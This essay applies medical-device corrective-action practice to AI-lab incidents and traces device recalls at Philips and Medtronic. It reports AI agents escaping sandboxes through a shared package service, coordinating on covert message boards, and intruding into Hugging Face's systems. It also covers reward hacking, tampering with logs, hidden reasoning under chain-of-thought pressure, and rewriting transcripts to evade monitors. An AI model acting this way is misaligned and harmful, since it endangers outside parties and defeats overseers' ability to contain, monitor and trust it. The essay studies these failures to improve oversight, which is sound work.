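OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, published in late August 2026, gives enough dates and decisions to trace the incident through these steps. The agents worked in separate sandboxes but got software packages from one shared internal service. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, and left a note on the service asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes became a message board. By 26 May agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the board, and also saw instances of internet access that OpenAI did not allow.

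On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Late on 4 July the volume of agent activity brought the service down. The next day responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it, and they opened a security incident. They applied fixes on 5 and 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

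Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and that afternoon they started a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI did not link its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, after an alert about other activity on OpenAI's infrastructure.

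| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI | Correction or corrective action | What a device-style rule would have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw the board and the disallowed internet access, but incident leaders were still unaware of the board in July | Neither | A record, a search for other cases and a report to those leaders |
| 27 June | On-call staff let the run continue | Neither | Escalation of a repeated problem and a hold on the run |
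| 5 July | Responders took the service offline, preserved evidence and revoked credentials | Correction | The same |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI closed the known route into the service, withdrew a shared credential from new work and told the supplier about the flaw | Corrective action for the break-in only | An investigation of why agents were trying to break in |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations | Neither | A hold until that investigation had produced an answer |
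| 19–29 July | OpenAI blocked the evaluation and shut down the model family | Correction | The same, but earlier |
| August | OpenAI published a four-part plan | Corrective action, partly unfinished | Verification of each part |

The fixes of 5 and 6 July could count as either a correction or a corrective action, depending on how one defines the problem. They were a corrective action if the problem was that agents had taken over a package service, because OpenAI removed the causes, which were the flaw and the shared credential. If the problem was that agents were escaping their sandboxes and working together, the fixes were only a correction. They closed one route, and the agents then found another flaw in the same service and another way to leave messages. A problem statement that mentioned the message board would have made this broader definition hard to avoid, but the leaders responsible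 for incident response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

After 19 July, OpenAI made its shutdown more thorough, stopping all work with the model family by 23 July and all training and use of the main model by 25 July. *Deployment corrections* had proposed preparations for this kind of restriction in 2023, but only for models that customers were already using. The model behind most of the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a plan written only for deployed models would not have covered it. OpenAI found one more version of the model in light use and shut it down on 29 July, which suggests that it did not have a complete list of versions when it began.

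### Where a rule would have forced a hold

The clearest missed opportunity came on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Responders had already identified the evaluation, the message board and the attempts to move through the network. A team had also seen the board and the disallowed access a month earlier, so the behaviour was a recurrence. Under the Global Harmonization Task Force's guidance, a firm may only correct a problem if it carries little risk or is unlikely to recur, but a recurrence indicates that the firm may need to remove the cause. If a written rule had required the run to stop after any repeated breach of isolation until a named manager released it, the on-call staff would not have had to decide whether to stop it.

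A search in late May for the extent of the problem would also have helped. On 13 and 26 May, agents in training runs and other research work had used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected with the July intrusion, but a reviewer who found it in May would have learned that agents were using strangers' accounts on Hugging Face.

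A device-style rule might still have let the run continue. Clause 8.5.2 requires corrective action to be proportionate to the effects of the nonconformities a firm has encountered. On 27 June there was no known harm to anyone outside the company, so a literal reading of the clause supports the on-call staff. Clause 8.5.3 instead ties preventive action to the effects of potential problems. A developer that wants to learn from near misses should base both corrective and preventive action on potential effects, as the task force in effect does when it asks firms to weigh the risk and the chance of recurrence.

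The definition of a nonconformity creates another gap. Agents built the first message board with credentials that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a flaw. Unless a written requirement barred agents in separate runs from communicating, the board alone broke no rule. The agents' internet access did break a rule, and that would have been enough to open a corrective action file. The broader definition of a control incident fits the board better because it includes breaches of implicit limits.

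### What the process would not have caught

CAPA starts from a recorded problem, and several of these problems had no record at the time. OpenAI later determined that agents first wrote a file to the service on 20 April, weeks before anyone noticed the board. Nobody, including the supplier, knew about the flaw that agents exploited after the restart. No alert led OpenAI to the intrusion while it was happening, so even a company that had run CAPA perfectly and approved the restart would have had no new problem to act on until 19 July.

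The early July fixes also left the model unchanged. OpenAI reports that the research agents that set up the new board had trained during the period when agents had the unintended board and internet access. Repairing the service could not undo what the model had learned during that period. To discover this in early July, investigators would have had to review months of training. OpenAI did that review only after the breach, using improved methods for recognising the behaviour.

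CAPA is also too slow to contain an incident during a run. Device makers carry it out over weeks or months, with committees that meet on a schedule. Agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July and extracted the first confidential information from the company's servers about 19 hours later. An AI developer could use CAPA to decide whether to restart an evaluation, but during a run it needs automatic blocks and someone with authority to stop the agents immediately.

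### The causes OpenAI named and its plan

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of causes. One is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original and copied it, and the grader rewarded the result. OpenAI's review found that this kind of cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

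Another is persistence on tasks that may be impossible. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

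Training also contributed to unauthorised communication. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and some learned to improvise other channels when they did not have it. Over one training run, the overall rate of such communication stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Finally, messages from other agents led some models to turn away from their own tasks and take on the group's goals.

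OpenAI says less about its own decisions. It accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but it is reviewing its handling of alignment incidents separately, and the technical report gives no cause for the decision of 27 June. OpenAI published a detailed account of causes in the model and a fair account of causes in the testing process, but very little about its system for handling failures, which the former device rule would also have covered. Under the task force's test, the on-call decision was a cause of the breach only if OpenAI already expected staff to stop a run in those circumstances. If it didn't, the lack of that expectation should be listed as a cause instead.

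The action plan has four parts:

- Security and containment: stricter isolation, fewer routes to the internet and regular automated attacks on OpenAI's own controls.
- Monitoring: wider checks on the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, with alerts to security and research staff.
- Alignment: more training against cheating and unauthorised access, and thresholds at which staff must intervene in a training run.
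- Incident response: written triggers for escalation and clear authority to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

The monitoring part contains the rule closest to a device maker's hold. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the responders knew that the alert was real, so under this rule they should have stopped the run. The rule also puts the burden of justification on whoever wants to continue.

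OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This test is useful evidence of verification, although the company ran it on an incident it already understood. In August, OpenAI was still developing parts of the plan, including a tool to stop evaluations across the company and a mechanism to end them if nobody answers a page. Staff therefore had a duty to pause but did not yet have all the tools to do it quickly.

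### A different account of the motive

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company's premises. They read OpenAI's data with the help of AI agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

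OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the evaluation made no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

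The right corrective action depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were looking for solutions, OpenAI could reduce the temptation by keeping solutions off outside servers. If they were trying to deceive the scorer, that would do little, and repairing the impossible tasks would matter more. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, which would be about 270 to 360 tasks, more than OpenAI's figure of 198. If both figures are right, models must have passed some impossible tasks by other means, and a developer that removed only the unsolved ones would leave part of the cause in place.

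The outside investigation also explains how agents adopted the goals of others. Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because it would help the board's research into cheating and because they tended to help their peers.

Some of the evidence was in doubt because agents had tampered with the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, though only in small and obvious tests. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the outsiders received. Device investigators can usually assume that a returned pump has not altered its own log, but AI agents can alter theirs, so investigators need a copy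 that the agents cannot access.

OpenAI set the investigation's dates and could redact non-public information, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well safeguards worked, and OpenAI's own response. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did much of the transcript reading, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them. Their account of motive is still the best available because it rests on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, but it cannot confirm the training causes that OpenAI named. Those untested causes are important because researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

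### Anthropic's change of explanation

Anthropic's assessment of its four cybersecurity incidents shows how a first investigation can end too early. In July 2026 the company described three as closer to operational failures, in which a misconfigured internet connection had apparently led the models to mistake real targets for part of a simulation. By September Anthropic had withdrawn that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what the models wrote.

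It had since tested the explanation by restarting the models from chosen points in the transcripts and changing the evidence they were given. When the evidence made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it was allowed to attack. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed. The same misconfiguration had exposed different faults in the two models, so a fix for one might not work for the other.

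Anthropic now names two causes in the models, biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both explanations can be correct, and they lead to different actions. Anthropic has set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and has added pre-release tests for the two behaviours.

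The company also had to search twice for the extent of the problem. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set in which the model had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while preparing material for METR, and in it they found a fourth incident, from January. After that, Anthropic ran a much larger search, in which a preliminary filter passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The January incident was the oldest that Anthropic disclosed, so the company had been running tests for about seven months after the failure first occurred.

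Anthropic then checked whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably, but those that read the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. OpenAI's plan relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, so OpenAI should verify it against an agent that misreads its situation as well as against agents that openly discuss cheating.

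### Whether learned behaviour has a root cause

Corrective action removes the cause of a failure, but learned behaviour may not have a cause that anyone can isolate. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, so the training tasks did not seem to reward it directly. Critics of root cause analysis in hospitals similarly complain that the name implies a single cause, and that investigators who expect one tend to stop looking once they find it.

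Under the device rules, a nonconformity can have more than one cause. The Global Harmonization Task Force says so in its definition of corrective action and asks investigators to describe the conditions that combined to produce the problem. In the Hugging Face case, these would include impossible tasks, long runs, a shared service, rewards for cheating during training and the decision to continue on 27 June. OpenAI could change any of them without knowing which came first.

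Contributing factors are easier to test in a model than in a hospital or a factory, because a developer can run the same model on the same task hundreds of times, changing one thing, while nobody can repeat an operation on the same patient that way. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that a model's tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's coding product. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Each result shows that a particular change reduces the behaviour, though neither identifies its origin. Many device investigators choose a fix before they have established that much.

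Part of the objection still holds, because a long list of contributing factors lets a company act on the cheapest and leave the rest, and gives no obvious stopping point. The task force's 80% guideline helps only if someone measures how much each factor contributes. More training is also the natural response to almost any fault in a model, as retraining staff is in a factory, so Tartal's suspicion of a fix that keeps reappearing applies equally to both.

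The reductions are also incomplete. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These reductions would not count as corrective action if it had to eliminate a cause. But FDA's explanation of the former rule, quoted by Tartal, asks firms to "eliminate or minimize" nonconformities to a degree that suits the size of the problem. A developer could meet that standard without finding a root cause, provided it stated beforehand how low the rate had to fall and kept the model away from live systems until the rate fell that far.

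## How to tell whether a fix worked

ISO 13485 lets a manufacturer choose how to check whether a corrective action worked. The usual method is an effectiveness check, a planned test of whether the action stopped the problem. A usable plan has a criterion set in advance, a sample size, a period, and a rule for reopening the case. For the silent pump alarm, the manufacturer might take 300 pumps from the next three months' production, stop each one, and require every alarm to sound within five seconds. It would reopen the case if any pump failed, or if a hospital reported another silent stoppage within a year.

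A team has to set the criterion for success before it chooses a fix, because people who have chosen a fix want it to succeed. In The FDA Group's *NeuraSignal's VP of Quality on Why Your CAPA System Isn't Driving Improvement*, Dan Eagles, whose company makes ultrasound equipment for detecting strokes, describes a warehouse where forklifts were causing damage. Investigators found that the two newest drivers had missed a training course. The firm trained them, but the damage rate stayed the same or rose. The new drivers were moving far more pallets a day than their colleagues, so they may have caused less damage per pallet. The firm would have closed the case if it had checked only that both drivers finished the course.

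### Waiting for recurrence and testing the repair

Eagles says that many firms wait three months and close the case if the problem has not come back. This works for frequent faults, but a fault that causes one failure a year on average would produce none in three months about 78% of the time, even if the fix did nothing. The firm would have to wait three years to reduce that chance to 5%. Eagles prefers to validate the repaired process directly where possible, by showing that staff can do the task correctly and that the process keeps working.

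Direct testing suits AI developers even better than device makers, because AI developers can recreate the conditions of a failure and run thousands of episodes (single attempts at a task) in a short time. Waiting to see whether the failure recurs is less reliable for them. The model, its instructions and the work people give it may all change over three months, so a lack of new failures may have nothing to do with the fix.

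A direct test covers only the failure that investigators have in mind. After OpenAI's July fixes, a test of the repaired route would have passed, even though agents then escaped through a different flaw in the same service. A developer therefore needs to test the fix directly before it restarts the work and monitor closely for a period afterwards.

### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each episode and the fix does nothing. If the episodes are independent, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)^n.

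| Failure rate before the fix | Chance of 500 clean episodes if the fix did nothing | Chance of 3,000 clean episodes if the fix did nothing | Clean episodes needed to bring the chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | Practically zero | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 74% | 29,956 |

If a failure occurs once in 1,000 episodes, 500 clean episodes after a fix are almost no evidence that the fix worked, because a run of that length would more often than not be clean even if the fix did nothing.

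The 3/n limit comes from the same formula and applies to episodes after a fix as well as to sampled transcripts. At 95% confidence, the highest rate consistent with n clean episodes is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

A test run with no failures does not prove that the fix removed the cause. A fix that only halved the failure rate, from 1 in 1,000 episodes to 1 in 2,000, would still produce no failures in 3,000 episodes 22% of the time. Requiring no failures can also reject a good fix. A fix that cut the rate tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, would have a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 episodes. If the developer instead ran 6,300 episodes and allowed up to two failures, a fix that had no effect would pass only 5% of the time, while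 the tenfold improvement would pass 97% of the time. The developer has to choose the criterion before testing, because anyone who has just seen two failures will be tempted to allow two.

### Correlated episodes and models that recognise a test

These calculations assume independent episodes. Test suites often run a limited set of tasks many times, and a model that handles a task safely once will probably do so again. A standard correction divides the number of episodes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ measures how alike the runs of one task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If a developer runs 30 tasks 100 times each and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 3,000 episodes count as about 275 independent ones and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 92. If every run of a task ends the same way, the developer has only 30 independent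 trials, and the limit is about 1 in 10. Adding tasks therefore helps much more than repeating them. Agents that can communicate are also not independent, since one agent's discovery can change what hundreds of others do.

Test results can also mislead if a model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity, on Claude Mythos Preview during behavioural tests. In about 29% of transcripts, the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write that down. If the same share applied to 3,000 clean episodes, and the model always behaved well when suspicious, only about 2,130 episodes would count as evidence, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1 in 710.

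That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the model is equally likely to be suspicious in every episode. A model might become suspicious mainly when an episode offers an obvious chance to misbehave. Its clean episodes would then tell us very little about how it behaves in real use, and running more of them would not help.

Reading a model's reasoning does not always show whether a fix worked. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, studied a model late in reinforcement learning. In some scenarios its reasoning about its situation was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being evaluated. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later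 versions sided more with the grader. If a model behaves well only to please a grader, a graded test of a fix may show only that the model has worked out what the grader wants.

Anthropic tries to limit this by keeping its checks separate from its fixes. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff who find a problem build a simple test that recreates it and develop the fix against that test, but take the training data from a different source. They do not train on or repeatedly tune against the company's monitoring and audits, which serve as the final check. With Mythos Preview, the most worrying early behaviour appeared in complex internal work and not in the test suite, so an effectiveness check for that model had to include real use.

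The count of failures also depends on how well the monitor detects them. Anthropic ran a key part of its training monitor on known reward hacks and found that it detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe issues. It did not reliably detect one in which the model states a wrong answer so confidently that a model acting as grader accepts it. A long run of episodes with no detections would not show that a fix for that hack had worked. Anthropic then let Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of detected hacks, with up to 50 attempts each and access to the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard because it does not train models against the monitor.

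### Why developers keep the chain of thought out of rewards

Developers rely on the chain of thought because models often write down that they are cheating. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, one model read another's reasoning during coding tasks and caught reward hacking much more effectively than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs.

Suppose a grader lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and training reinforces both. *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes the OpenAI researchers' warning that direct pressure on the text can quickly produce agents that "hide their intent while continuing to misbehave". Rewarding reassuring text carries the same risk, since a model can write it regardless of what it does next.

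### Accidental training at Anthropic and OpenAI

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code, the software that scores a model's attempts, read the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

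Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other cases. A separate technical error showed graders the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders also saw the reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to prevent this.

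Anthropic does not know how much the 8% error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to reason covertly or keep secrets. In a test that required completing a secret side task without revealing it, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. This comparison cannot establish whether the error contributed, because the error also affected Opus 4.6, the immediate predecessor.

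The error may have had little effect. Code that checks only whether a spreadsheet is correct would give the same score whatever the reasoning contained. But Anthropic says that in some cases the reasoning reached preference models, which score responses by judgement and could easily mark down a stated plan to cheat.

Redwood Research estimates that a few hours of work should have been enough to notice the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a process that caught such faults fairly reliably. Redwood speculates that many teams were building training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It also says the incidents do not represent Anthropic's safety work in general, because the company relied little on the chain of thought in its risk assessment. In its own report, Anthropic partly concedes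 the criticism of its processes. It says that errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflected a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable models, although it does not believe they pose significant risks in the model the report covers.

OpenAI found a similar fault by building a system to detect when graders can read the chain of thought and applying it to past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done substantial damage. Access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and a measure of how well monitors could read the models' intentions stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also reran the training of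 a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no change in that measure, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI gave Redwood Research an early draft, then added answers to the reviewers' most important questions. Redwood mostly agrees with the conclusion, but shows how a small but serious effect could have gone undetected in both tests. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time even if neither could read the reasoning, so the comparison could not rule out a 1% effect from access to the reasoning.

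In one of Redwood's hypothetical cases, the model mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the episodes scored by a faulty grader. The grader penalizes each mention, and the model learns to stop mentioning the goal. About 1.5 of every 100,000 episodes overall would contain such a mention. By the 3/n rule, a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of finding one, or about 3,000 if records showed which episodes the faulty grader had scored. The reviewer would also need transcripts from before the model learned to stop.

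### Whether the error at Anthropic was a recurrence

Whether the 8% error was a recurrence depends on how Anthropic described the smaller error in Opus 4.6. If it recorded a particular bug near the end of training, the 8% error was a new problem. If it recorded that reward code had read text it should not have, the 8% error broke the same requirement again. The broader description is better because it would have led staff to look for other ways the text could reach a grader.

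Opus 4.6 had both the smaller error and the larger one, so a search for the extent of the problem should have been the first check to catch the larger error. Redwood suggests inspecting 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% were faulty, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The inspector would have to know that exposed reasoning was a fault, and Redwood thinks Anthropic may not have made that clear.

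An effectiveness check would have given Anthropic a second opportunity to find the larger error. Inspecting the next model's reward inputs after fixing the smaller error would almost certainly have revealed it. This might have protected Mythos Preview, depending on how much of its training remained. Opus 4 is a different case because Anthropic had no settled rule against exposure at the time.

At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 100 episodes would have had a 1% chance of including one affected by the smaller error, and inspectors would have needed about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Redwood proposes a test that software can run at that scale, which changes only the reasoning text in an episode and checks whether the score changes by more than its normal variation. This tests the repaired process directly, as Eagles recommends, and does not depend on how the model behaves.

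| Part of the plan | Effectiveness check for exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Criterion | No reasoning text in the reward code's input, and no change in score when only that text changes |
| Sample size | 300 episodes from each group of environments, to limit exposure in each to about 1%, plus 30,000 automated tests across the whole run |
| Period | Before training starts, throughout the run with extra samples near the end, and again for the next model |
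| Rule for reopening | One confirmed exposure in any model reopens the original case |

Sampling each group separately matters because the 8% error affected only three areas. OpenAI's automated scan could be better than sampling if it covers every run, but OpenAI would also need to test the scan by planting a grader that can read the reasoning and checking whether the scan finds it.

### How a fix can defeat its own measure

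Google has published the clearest figures on the effects of such pressure. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives the details.

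Over the run, words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer using the frequency of words about hacking as its measure would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first run.

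If the 26% rise in those features reflects an equal rise in hacks, there were 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Silent hacks would have increased from 112 to about 459, roughly fourfold. A monitor that relied on the model's own account would have missed most of that growth.

The penalty was applied to the chain of thought, the same text used for the measurement. A pump manufacturer would get a similar result if it tried to reduce complaints about alarms by making complaints harder to file. The check has to use something that the fix did not directly change, so it can't use the chain of thought after any pressure has been applied to it.

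The best replacement is a measure of what the model did. A developer can set tasks that have no honest solution, so any pass must be a shortcut regardless of what the model writes. It can also score solutions with hidden tests that a shortcut would fail, or plant an obvious shortcut and record whether the model uses it. If training put pressure on one of these measures, the model could improve its score by taking fewer shortcuts, but not by leaving them out of what it writes. The model could still learn shortcuts that the tests do not cover, or behave well only when it recognises a test. The developer should therefore keep some tasks out of training and also check samples of real work.

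Internal signals offer another measure that does not depend on what the model writes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear signal inside models accompanies reward hacking, and that probes, small detectors that read the network's internal activity, can pick it up in real time. A developer could use probes after a fix to look for hacks that the model's writing doesn't reveal. But if the developer also used them to set rewards, a model might learn to hack without producing the signal, and the developer would need another measure to detect those hacks.

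## Device recalls in which corrective action failed

Three manufacturers, each running a legally required QMS, took three to six years to recall devices after the first documented sign of a fault. Philips Respironics makes breathing machines, Medtronic makes insulin pumps, and St. Jude Medical, which Abbott bought in January 2017, made implantable defibrillators. All three had written CAPA procedures and eventually opened files on the faults. The delays came mostly from staff judgements about which products to examine, which cases to count, how to estimate the risk and when to close the file.

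| | Philips Respironics | Medtronic | St. Jude Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Foam in the air path breaks down | Ring that holds the insulin cartridge breaks | Lithium clusters short-circuit the battery |
| First documented signal | October 2015 | June 2016 or earlier | September 2011 |
| CAPA opened | April 2018 as a request, June 2019 as a formal CAPA | June 2016 | December 2013 |
| Recall | June 2021 | November 2019 | October 2016 |
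| Delay | 5 years 8 months | 3 years 5 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Step that failed | Finding how far the problem extended | Estimating the risk, then checking the fix | Investigating the cause |

Most of the evidence comes from FDA inspections. An inspector's observations are not the agency's final findings, and the court settlements with Philips and St. Jude resolved allegations without a finding of liability.

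### Philips: a file that covered too few products

Philips used polyester-based polyurethane foam to quieten its ventilators and its CPAP and BiPAP machines, which treat sleep apnoea by blowing air through a mask. The foam can break down in heat and humidity, and the user may then inhale or swallow black particles, or breathe in chemicals.

After inspecting the Philips Respironics plant in Murrysville, Pennsylvania, FDA (2021) traced the problem to October 2015, when the company received complaints about foam in its Trilogy ventilators and wrote to its foam supplier. The next month, another Philips company told its technicians to start replacing the affected part during maintenance. Philips Respironics knew of this but documented no investigation. In August 2016, the supplier confirmed that the foam was likely to degrade, and a laboratory report found that this type of foam had poor resistance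 to heat and humidity. By November, a second report had identified foams that did far better.

Philips first opened a file on the foam in April 2018. The file was a request for a formal CAPA, which needed a review board's approval, and staff closed it 69 days later without one. It covered only two Trilogy models, although the CPAP and BiPAP machines contained the same foam. When Philips reviewed its complaints in 2021, it confirmed 110 from 2014 to 2017 about degraded foam. About 30 concerned Trilogy ventilators, and the other 80 or so concerned machines the file did not cover.

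The risk assessment in the file rated harm as unlikely. One reason given was that a patient's airways would trap any particles and the patient would cough them up. But people who use these ventilators often have unhealthy lungs, and some breathe through an opening in the neck. Another reason was that a humidifier or bacterial filter would stop particles, but the ventilator works without either. The company's own form allowed a rating that low after harm had occurred only if the incident was isolated, and the assessment listed 17 cases.

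Philips responded by scheduling replacement of the foam parts in Trilogy ventilators. It did not check whether this worked and did not report it to FDA as a correction. According to an internal email from August 2018, tests had confirmed that the foam broke down in heat and humidity, and the company had decided to keep it in the Trilogy design.

The formal CAPA of June 2019 finally covered all the machine types but took 22 months to produce a decision. Senior managers discussed the foam at every management review from January 2020 but, according to the inspector, took no further corrective action until April 2021. By then, tests under the CAPA had shown that the degraded foam was toxic to cells and could cause mutations. Also in April 2021, a batch of the wrong polyurethane foam reached the production line for a newer ventilator, the Trilogy Evo. The inspector found no written agreement setting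 quality requirements for the supplier.

The most widely quoted number in the case, 222,000 complaints, is the least reliable. FDA got it by searching complaints since 2008 for words such as "particles", "debris" and "black". Citeline's *‘A Very Broad Search’* reports that the chief executive of Royal Philips, the parent company, disputed the claim that the company had ignored hundreds of thousands of complaints. Philips confirmed 1,254 foam complaints between 2014 and April 2021, about 0.6% of the keyword hits. That count is too low, because it left out 7 of the 17 cases in the company's 2018 file. An AI developer that searches transcripts by keyword should expect a similarly wide gap between hits and confirmed cases. To estimate the true number, it would have to read a sample of the transcripts the search flagged and a sample of those it didn't.

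The recall affected 15 million devices worldwide, according to FDA's *Federal Court Enters Consent Decree Against Philips Respironics*. Before April 2021, Philips had sent FDA only 30 reports that it linked to the foam, none involving an injury. Between April 2021 and September 2023, FDA received more than 116,000, including 561 reports of a death, according to its *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024). FDA cautions that such reports usually cannot establish cause. Much of the increase probably came from publicity, since the foam had been degrading for years.

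In April 2024 a federal court barred Philips from making most of these devices at its Pennsylvania plants until it met certain conditions. One condition is that an outside expert must assess whether the company's tests can show that the replacement silicone foam will last for the life of the device, in effect an independent review of an effectiveness check. There was good reason to require this, because some of the repaired machines have been recalled again, according to the Justice Department's *Court Enjoins Philips Respironics*. The government also alleged that the violations resembled those behind earlier warning letters to the company, so Philips may have had the same weakness in its QMS for years.

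### Medtronic: a low risk estimate and an early closure

In a MiniMed 600 insulin pump, a retainer ring locks the insulin cartridge in place. If the ring breaks, the pump can deliver too much or too little insulin, and either can be fatal. Medtronic responded well at first. It opened a CAPA in June 2016 when complaints about broken rings increased, found that the clear ring was the cause, and designed a stronger black one.

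The problem was with the pumps that patients already had. FDA's *Medtronic, Inc. MARCS-CMS 617539* (2021), a warning letter, explains that the company's formula underestimated the probability of harm. Medtronic used the formula to rate serious harm "improbable", which meant no recall under its procedure. It planned to write to customers about the ring but dropped the plan in the autumn of 2016. By the time it started a recall on 20 November 2019, it had received over 74,000 complaints about the rings and had reported more than 57,000 of them to FDA. The agency received these reports as the reporting duty intended, but the recall still took more than three years.

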